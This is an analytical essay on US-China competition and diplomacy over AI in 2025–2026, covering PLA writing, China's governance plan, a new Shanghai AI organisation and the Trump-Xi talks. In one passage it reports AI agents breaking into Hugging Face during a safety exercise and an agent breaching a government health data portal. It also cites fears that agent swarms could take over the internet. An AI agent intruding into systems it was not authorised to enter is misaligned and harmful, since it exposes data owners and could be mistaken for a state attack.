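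China's expensive nuclear buildup is evidence of fear, but AI is only one possible cause. China began digging the missile silos before ChatGPT appeared, and it already had reasons to worry about accurate American missiles and missile defence. It may also want a larger arsenal for a war over Taiwan or for prestige. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), China's white paper gives only a limited view of the reasons for the buildup, although it is the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear policy in some 20 years.

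Xi and Biden's agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons does not address this problem, because a human could still order an attack on launchers that AI had found. An earlier CSET brief, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, advised Washington to keep negotiations on AI weapons separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. If Beijing thinks AI endangers its arsenal, it is unlikely to accept that separation.

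### Doubts that the machines work

Some Chinese writers think the technology is not ready for war. During the Anthropic dispute, a scholar at Fudan University argued that large language models such as Claude were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that nobody could guarantee their reliability on the battlefield. He also warned that the Pentagon's demands could fuel an arms race.

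PLA authors have similar doubts, though usually about their own army. In the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they worried that AI would invent facts, make mistakes no human would think to look for, and hide information that did not fit its patterns. Two of them wrote that AI might only change the nature of the "fog of war", the confusion of battle, without clearing it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, in the Lancaster sample, warned that adopting AI based on vague hopes could bring inefficiency and disorder.

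American systems would have the same faults, so an officer who believed all this should be less afraid that AI will soon make the United States unbeatable. Replicator's missed target would also reassure him. He might be more afraid of an accident, such as a drone mistaking a Chinese patrol boat for an attacker. Jiang Bin's warning about *The Terminator* concerned this sort of danger. It is hard to reconcile with his warning about hegemony, because a government that had lost control of its weapons could hardly use them to rule others. Someone could still hold both views if he thought that Washington wants overwhelming superiority and will blunder in pursuing it.

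### Who gains from American strength

PLA authors have an obvious reason to exaggerate American progress. An officer who wants money for drones or changes to how the PLA trains its commanders is more likely to get them if his superiors think the Americans are far ahead. The Lancaster sample fits this well. Most of the articles urge China to act quickly, and Wang Li's employer makes military electronics, so it stood to gain business from the additional research he called for. An army research fund supported the PLA's most cited article on AlphaGo.

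Wang and colleagues write that news reports about PLA AI tend to follow propaganda needs and may leave out weaknesses, while the journals discuss them openly. This is also consistent with officers writing about weaknesses to win larger budgets, since they would want their colleagues and superiors to read about them but would have no reason to tell the public.

An honest officer might do the same, however, because the PLA discusses its problems in the professional journals. The United States was ahead in most of these fields, and people can believe an argument that also benefits them. Li and Du's article shows that not every author was lobbying for faster adoption. It would help to know how often PLA authors report American failures. An analyst who followed Replicator in good faith would mention that it fell short, while one using it to obtain money would probably leave that out.

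Whichever explanation is right, this literature is better evidence of how Chinese officers rate American capabilities than of what they think Washington intends. Officers seeking funds need to show only that the United States is strong. The budget motive also does little to explain China's official papers for the United Nations, which Beijing writes to restrain Washington and win support from developing countries.

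American analysts have the same incentive. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), from the American defence research centre CNA, examined Chinese writing on AI in war and suggested that the US military begin preparing for a PLA that AI had made more effective. Chinese engineers had been citing American plans for the same purpose, so each side's publications give the other reasons to spend.

### China's programme as Washington sees it

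American officials can also find signs of Chinese ambition outside the journals. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Xi told the Politburo on 30 July 2026 that China should make more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligent" military system, and the defence ministry promised a week later to do so. Researchers at CSET collected 2,857 notices of Chinese defence contracts related to AI from 2023 and 2024. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

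Some Chinese statements of military aims would alarm Beijing if Americans made them. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the PLA's strategy aimed at "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". She seems to have meant that China should pull a generation ahead. If a Pentagon official wrote the same about China, China's foreign ministry would have good grounds to complain that the US was seeking absolute military advantage.

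Beijing's official position allows for such ambitions. The 2021 paper calls for restraint but accepts that countries will keep developing advanced weapons for "legitimate defense". In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026). In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) conclude that Chinese actors are deliberately ambiguous so that they can balance international cooperation against national security.

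Defence Minister Dong Jun called for shared rules on AI at a military forum in Beijing on 16 September 2026. A week later Stanley rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". An American who had read Fu would think Dong was trying to slow the United States down while China caught up, and a Chinese officer who heard Stanley speak of dominance would see little point in waiting for rules.

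## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan

China proposed rules for civilian AI more than a year before Dong Jun called for shared rules on military AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, a government-sponsored conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the same day. It described AI as "an international public good", while the American plan committed the United States to winning a race.

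The timing is weak evidence that the Chinese plan was a reply to the American one. Officials could hardly have drafted 13 points in the three days between the two plans, and China has held the conference every year since 2018, according to Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference*. The plans also serve different purposes, since the American plan assigns work to federal agencies, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to other governments that does not bind any country, including China.

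### Thirteen points and a speech

Most of the plan is about spreading AI. It calls on countries to build data centres faster, use AI in factories, farms and hospitals, pool data, and help poorer countries build their own systems. It also promotes open-source AI, which developers publish so that anyone can run or alter it. The tenth point covers safety and calls for risk assessments, a testing system, stricter management of riskier AI, and shared information about threats.

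Premier Li Qiang was blunter when he opened the conference. He said a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI their "exclusive game", according to Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*. He also complained of an AI chip shortage and limits on the exchange of talent, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Li named no country, but the United States was the one restricting chips.

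Li then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, through which countries could share expertise and talent. Li ranks below Xi, but a premier's speech states official policy, so Beijing clearly wanted the world to hear his complaint about monopoly. It is less clear that the complaint expresses fear of American power. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres was not warning of an American bid for dominance, so similar wording doesn't show that Li was.

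### What changed after 2023

Li's complaint was nearly two years old and came from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi announced on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Again the text must have been ready beforehand, but Beijing had already had a year to consider the first controls. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observes that the initiative borrowed British and American language about testing models and managing risk, and also used that language to defend China's access to AI.

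The 2025 plan builds on the initiative but leaves out most of its objections.

| Subject | Initiative of October 2023 | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolies | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Blocs | Opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI | No mention |
| Military AI | Asks major countries above all to be prudent | No mention |
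| Human control | AI must always remain under it | Asks for "controllability" |
| Computing power | No mention | Wants faster construction and a common standard |
| United Nations | Supports talks on an institution to govern AI | Calls the UN "the main channel" and backs its new scientific panel and dialogue |

China had not dropped the objections, since Li repeated the main one the day the plan came out. The drafters probably wanted a text that governments on good terms with Washington could support. The missing clause on military AI is also uninformative, because China had addressed that subject in separate papers. Xi returned to two of the missing themes in July 2026. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he said that AI must stay under human control, and he opposed stretching the idea of national security or putting one country's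 security above that of others.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

Xi spoke the day after the signing of the agreement to found the organisation that Li had proposed. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the official record from China's foreign ministry, confirms that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed it on 16 July. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members.

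China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian news site Vesti. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai, but its members held their first meeting in Beijing, where Iran suggested a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

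The ministry describes the organisation as an independent body that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Russian business site Klerk.ru adds that it will help members coordinate national strategies and run joint research and teaching. None of these accounts mentions powers to inspect laboratories, limit models or punish members.

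Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their abilities, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Xi has also proposed cooperation on open-source AI to BRICS, the group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China.

### Balancing, influence or safety

These initiatives could be a form of balancing, in which a state that can't match a rival's strength builds rules and organisations to limit that strength. The 2023 clause against monopolies and exclusive groups is the best evidence for this. In late 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that the new organisation was China's answer to Pax Silica. Li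 had proposed the organisation that July, so it cannot have begun as an answer, though Pax Silica may have given Beijing a reason to hurry.

The organisation's functions are poorly suited to balancing against an American bid for dominance. Common technical standards would not slow an American laboratory, and no other known member trains models near the frontier, so China could not combine such work with its own. The organisation could do more to reduce other countries' dependence on American technology, which Cai and Wang want China to counter by cooperating more closely with developing countries.

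That cooperation could also make some countries dependent on China. A ministry in Africa that buys Chinese servers because they meet the agreed standard will find it expensive to change suppliers later. The plan's twelfth point calls for leading countries to arrange "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which suggests that one of the plan's aims is to sell AI. Xi's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years also looks like an inexpensive bid for goodwill, since it comes to roughly eight places a year per country if spread evenly over about 130 countries.

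The clause making the UN the main channel fits least well with a bid for influence, because China can set the agenda more easily in an organisation it founded than in a UN body where Americans and Europeans have seats. The plan also supports both of the UN's new forums on AI and gives a role to the established standards bodies, in which Western companies are strong. China later weakened this evidence by creating its organisation outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out, although the founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing.

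Concern for safety explains the tenth point and the 2023 demand that people be able to review, monitor and trace AI systems. The organisers also gave a platform at the 2025 opening to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about losing control of AI, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both called for international cooperation on safety, according to TechNode (2025).

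But the plan's second point encourages "bold experimentation", and its fifth would make powerful AI easier to obtain. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative's promise to keep AI away from terrorists. The drafters noticed the problem, since they ask for safety guidelines for open-source developers and for the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technology, but they don't say what counts as sensitive.

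The three motives can coexist. Officials who worry about safety may have written one point, and officials who promote exports another. Influence explains the most because it accounts for the membership, the training places and the functions of the new organisation. All of this fits the containment reading, in which China resents American restrictions and wants customers and friends outside the American camp.

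The plan also gives little support to the dominance reading. A government that expected American data centres to produce an irresistible weapon would have reason to ask for a limit on the largest ones, but China proposed no limits and asked everyone to build data centres faster. Beijing could still fear an American breakthrough, because a country that is behind has good reason not to propose a freeze that would stop its own laboratories from catching up.

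### American and allied doubts

No member of the G7 or the European Union was among Waico's original 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The article argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority, though it says Western readers may be tempted to dismiss it as theatre. If that is right, the United States loses by staying out, because members can agree on standards without it, and American companies may later have to meet those standards to sell in Jakarta or Brasília.

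Washington had already objected to this sort of project. The American AI Action Plan said that international bodies were promoting burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directed officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to centralise control over AI. That objection would apply to a UN agency as much as to an organisation in Shanghai, so Washington's refusal is not only about China.

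*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), published by ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards, describes the plan as reflecting an ambition to shape global governance amid growing competition. The charge is fair, but the White House has said it also wants to set global standards. Each government treats its own standards as a service to the world but considers the other's a grab for power.

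The 2023 initiative gives democratic governments a further reason for doubt. It tells companies to respect each country's laws and opposes using AI to interfere in its "social systems and social order". This would protect a small country from foreign disinformation, but it would also help a government stop a foreign chatbot from discussing its political prisoners.

### What a restraint regime could use

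If the United States and China are both to hold back from seeking dominance in AI, they need an agreed limit and a way to check that neither has crossed it. The plan provides no limit and no way to check compliance, but some of its clauses could help a negotiator.

The plan's most useful provision may be its call for a "unified computing power standard system", so that data centres in different countries can work together. The drafters probably included it for commercial reasons, but any cap on the size of a training run would also need a common way to count computing power. American and Chinese chips differ in speed and in how well they work in large groups, so without a common measure the two sides could agree to the same numerical limit but interpret it differently.

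The tenth point's proposals on sharing information and preparing for emergencies could also help prevent retaliation for an accident mistaken for sabotage. If an American data centre failed and Washington suspected China, engineers on both sides who already exchanged accident reports might establish that a cooling pump had broken before anybody retaliated. The plan does not mention sabotage. Such exchanges may also develop outside the Shanghai organisation, since Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI directly.

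The plan also suggests platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. This saves money when the product is a medical chatbot, but it is closer to the opposite of verification. A government that feared a secret superintelligence project would want its own people to do the checking.

The plan does not require any country to declare its large training runs, admit inspectors or refrain from building any kind of model. Even if both governments carried out every point, neither would know more about what was being trained in the other's country, whether at the Stargate site in New Mexico or the campus in Inner Mongolia.

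An organisation that starts by spreading a technology can acquire stronger powers later. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and guard against its misuse, and its inspections became far more extensive after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to that agency from the start, whereas the United States does not belong to the Shanghai organisation. Even if its members agreed to inspections, these would not cover American data centres.

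## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the Trump-Xi talks

China's governance plan asked every country to build AI faster. In September 2026, the head of an American AI company called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Chinese officials and state media objected.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the Los Angeles Times, he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines so that America would stay ahead.

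### A slowdown that preserves the lead

From an American point of view, these two requests fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States leads by 12 months of progress. If American companies halved their pace for a year and Chinese companies did not, the lead would shrink to six months. Anyone who feared a Chinese lead would want a way to slow China too, and chip controls are the one Washington already has.

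The same arithmetic looks worse from Beijing, because even an equal slowdown favors the country that is ahead, whatever its author intends. If both countries halved their pace, the gap would stay the same size, but China would need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the level American companies have today. If chip controls then slowed China further, the gap would grow.

Anthropic has given Chinese readers other grounds for suspicion. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI, says export controls have protected their advantage in compute, and says companies in democratic nations have built "the tools for AI dominance". The paper is about keeping the Chinese Communist Party from catching up, so "dominance" probably means a secure lead, but a reader in Beijing need not interpret it that way.

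Amodei had already faced a version of this objection in English. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a commentary on one of his earlier essays, argued that he never discussed the security dilemma and was making an arms race more likely by stressing hostility towards China. His September essay partly answers this criticism by accepting that a slowdown needs Chinese cooperation, but it doesn't explain why China would cooperate on those terms.

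### "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

Global Times replied first, in a 13 September editorial that dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China, "packed with containment provisions" and in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI. When a reporter asked about the essay the next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance".

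Guo's answer carries much more authority than the editorial, and the quoted part is milder, naming neither Amodei nor the United States. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, paraphrases him at greater length, reporting that he also objected to technological containment and to exclusive blocs that would hold back developing countries. China had already criticized such blocs in its 2023 initiative, so he was mostly restating an old position. The most vivid charge again came from a state-run tabloid that is a poor guide to the leadership's views.

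The minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, had also written about AI in a recent article, calling for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". The Los Angeles Times does not present this as a reply to Amodei, and it shouldn't count as one. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so the phrase could cover runaway AI, foreign spying or both. Still, the article shows that a senior official whose job is to watch foreign threats was willing to discuss AI as a risk to manage while the foreign ministry was complaining of fearmongering.

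Lizzi Lee put the Chinese objection more calmly than Global Times did, asking what cooperation would look like while Washington restricted China's compute. She also said that each government wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". By her account, both fear depending on the other. China's rare-earth controls and its limits on buying H200s fit that account well, and Beijing could have adopted both without expecting an American superweapon.

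President Trump's remarks on 13 September were more alarming for Beijing than the essay. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI, said the United States was leading China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins." A bid for dominance assumes a race with a single winner, and this time the president, rather than a company executive, was describing one. But Trump did not say what the winner would gain. Guo's quoted reply the next day was about the essay, and within a week one of China's vice-premiers was discussing AI with Trump's treasury secretary. Either Beijing did not take the remark as a threat or it has learned to discount Trump's rhetoric.

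### From New York to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On September 20, six days after Guo's remark, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade consultations that included AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

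According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The qualification matters because the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. There, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports, China said it was willing to work with the United States on global rules and, in the same session, protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

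Both governments put trade officials in charge, which suggests that they found AI easier to discuss as part of their economic relationship than as a military danger. They may also have chosen He and Bessent because the two were already meeting regularly. The officials discussing AI accidents were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, which gave China a reason to be agreeable about AI whatever it believed.

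Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Recent accidents had shown why such a channel might be useful. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese systems, it was unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

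Neither government had said publicly what counted as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Paul Triolo pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its companies report serious accidents.

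Nothing in the September agreement would slow AI development. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps 18 months, and thought a slowdown would give it away. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said. He complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Global Times had also rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would protect the American lead.

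### A dialogue with two names

The two governments' accounts of the agreement match but use different terms for its subject. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses only "AI".

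The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, which Beijing neither confirmed nor denied, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In a statement on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. Diplomats use such phrases to avoid a quarrel without conceding anything. The ministry still called the technology artificial intelligence in the same statement.

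This courtesy is mild evidence that Beijing did not take the term as a declaration of intent. If Beijing had thought Washington was racing to build superintelligence, it could easily have asked what the term meant. But it could also have asked privately while flattering Trump in public.

The same ambiguity affects reports of the later talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in November but did not define it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have, then quotes "Superintelligence is Arriving", a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang. Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in its original sense. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a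 system a thousand times smarter than people, and called on researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted his essay and went further, asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the next round of talks would lead the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing, and Beijing protested.

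Trump and Xi met anyway in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said both men were very interested in "SI" but thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech site iDNES.cz reported.

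The most specific result came from Bessent, who told the American television channel CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese readout mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. The site also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, but so far it rests on Bessent's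 account alone.

It is less clear whether the dialogue itself took place. Bessent had talked about holding it in Shenzhen, and United Daily News reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November. If officials met that day, no result was widely known by early December. By then, the September promise of a November exchange had produced a verbal understanding about military AI and a shared wish for safeguards, but no published definition of an incident and no announcement that the channel was working.

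American and Chinese military officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington at the beginning of November and discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th. But the memorandum promised in September remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that he thought the Chinese understood that Washington was not trying to strangle them. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Miami.

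### Objecting and negotiating at once

Two conclusions from these months are each partly right, because Beijing's complaints and the talks concerned different things. One is that an offer of restraint looks like containment when the side making it also withholds chips. The other is that Beijing's public complaints are mostly for show, since it negotiates in private.

Beijing objected to a slowdown that would leave it behind, but it negotiated about accidents. An incident channel would not reduce China's compute or lock in its place in the race, so joining one is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on training. The timing doesn't show that Beijing changed its position either. Even before Guo criticised the essay, Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI at their September summit, and his remarks did not prevent talks that both governments had reason to want.

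China announced the dialogue itself and repeatedly publicised it, so "in private" is also misleading. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) carried Xinhua's report of a spokesperson's promise to continue. On 1 October, a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net welcomed the dialogue as a way to reduce misjudgement and also criticised technology barriers. China had raised that complaint in the Geneva talks in 2024. Its officials seem to see no contradiction between negotiating and criticising, just as American and Soviet negotiators saw none in discussing missiles while denouncing each other.

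Trade is another possible explanation for the talks. Garcia Herrero, the Natixis economist, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's administration to prevent more controls. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, the first time he had welcomed a foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012. He might have done that to protect a trade truce, whatever he feared about American AI.

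Xi's requests are more revealing than the talks themselves. In the published Chinese accounts, he asked for coordination on safety and human control but not for limits on the largest training runs, and his officials complained about chips. He may have asked for more in private, but the public requests fit a leadership that worries about accidents and resents containment.

In a Fox News interview that week, Trump also suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones existed, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. Beijing could reasonably call it containment, but would struggle to present it as a bid for an irresistible lead.

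Nobody has yet tested whether Beijing finds a slowdown unacceptable because of the chip controls. Amodei could not offer to lift them, and Trump did not want a slowdown. If Washington offered both to slow its own laboratories and to ease the controls, and China still refused, Global Times' complaint about containment would look like an excuse.

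## Where Chinese experts disagree about American aims

Chinese experts largely agree that American restrictions hurt China, but they disagree about the motive. Some think the United States is seeking military supremacy, others that it is acting out of fear, and others that it is competing for customers. Beijing has reason to try reassuring Washington if it thinks the motive is fear, but not if it thinks Washington wants supremacy for its own sake.

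### Militarisation, fear and markets

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, is the most confrontational of these experts. At a peace conference in Penang, Malaysia, in early September 2026, he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" in everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software. He added that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026).

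Gao talked about open-source models, which would give the world an alternative to American ones, and about China's control of rare earths, which he thought would make it harder for Washington to turn AI into weapons. Without that context, his vow sounds like a threat to sabotage American laboratories. La República's *China desafía a Estados Unidos en la carrera por la inteligencia artificial* (2026) attributed the vow to Beijing, but Gao was speaking as a think-tank official. The foreign ministry's wording is milder. It has asked countries to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage but has not vowed to stop them.

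Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the two countries face a security dilemma. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) looks for each element of Herz's concept in the AI rivalry. No binding treaty governs AI, and neither government is sure what the other intends. China's rise and its industrial plans made Americans fear for their global leadership, so Washington screened investment, tightened export controls and blacklisted Chinese companies in the name of national security. She writes that China sees these measures as efforts to contain its AI, "preserve U.S. hegemony" and deny it a legitimate right to progress.

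Xiao's diagnosis of a spiral is in some tension with the view she attributes to China, that the United States is determined to preserve its hegemony. In Glaser's strict version of the spiral model, both states want only safety, and a state determined to preserve its hegemony may want more. The diagnosis and the view are compatible if the view describes how American actions look from China rather than what motivates them. Xiao's wording allows this reading and so leaves room for Chinese perceptions to be wrong, whereas Gao presents American aims as fact.

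Xiao works at an academic centre that holds exchanges with Americans. Brookings (2025) lists her and Lu Chuanying as speakers at a January 2025 event on AI. Lu wrote in 2025 that Washington was seeking absolute dominance. These contacts help Xiao explain Chinese views abroad, but they don't show that China's leaders agree with her.

Other observers also see fear in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that the problem was more psychological than technical. Chinese experts quoted in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, also think anxiety about China is distorting American priorities. Fear as a motive is only partly reassuring for Beijing, because a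 frightened government may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

Of these experts, Di Dongsheng has the clearest ties to policymaking. He is deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University in Beijing and has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the state economic planning agency. *China's AI Strategy*, his essay of September 2025, compares American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality. In his view, the companies expect a general model to become suddenly enlightened and godlike. He writes that Chinese AI is more like an experienced craftsman, doing useful work in mines, ports and hospitals.

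Di thinks China can prevail by winning over other countries. He wants it to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many of them as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He likens the strategy to Mao's plan of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Some of Trump's advisers also describe the contest as one over whose technology other countries adopt. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world ran on American technology, not Chinese.

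Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gives the most commercial explanation. Chen and Chen report in *Chinese and US experts agree* that he believed Washington had taken its view of the contest from Silicon Valley and expected one country to crush the rest, as a winning company crushes its competitors. He thought this assumption might be wrong. The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025) reports that he said in November 2025 that the leader in any market naturally wants to stay first, while a follower opens up its models to win users. He did not think this made America bad or China good.

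Lee explains how business habits shape Washington's thinking, but he does not quite say that Washington only wants money. He is a businessman, not an official, but his ideas have spread. According to American Affairs, his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* best states what may be the most influential Chinese view of AI, that it is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Among academics, Zhang Zhipeng comes closest to a commercial view, calling the government a mere tenant of AI companies.

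### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about the technology. Di suspects that the American breakthrough "may never arrive" and expects the AI bubble to burst by 2030. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited companies that had found AI slower than human programmers, but a year later *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) described AI coding agents as playing a crucial role in AI engineering.

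Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, America's huge data centres alone could not produce it. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is much more worried, but about AI itself rather than Washington. He wrote that the danger of human extinction from AI was "growing by the day", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

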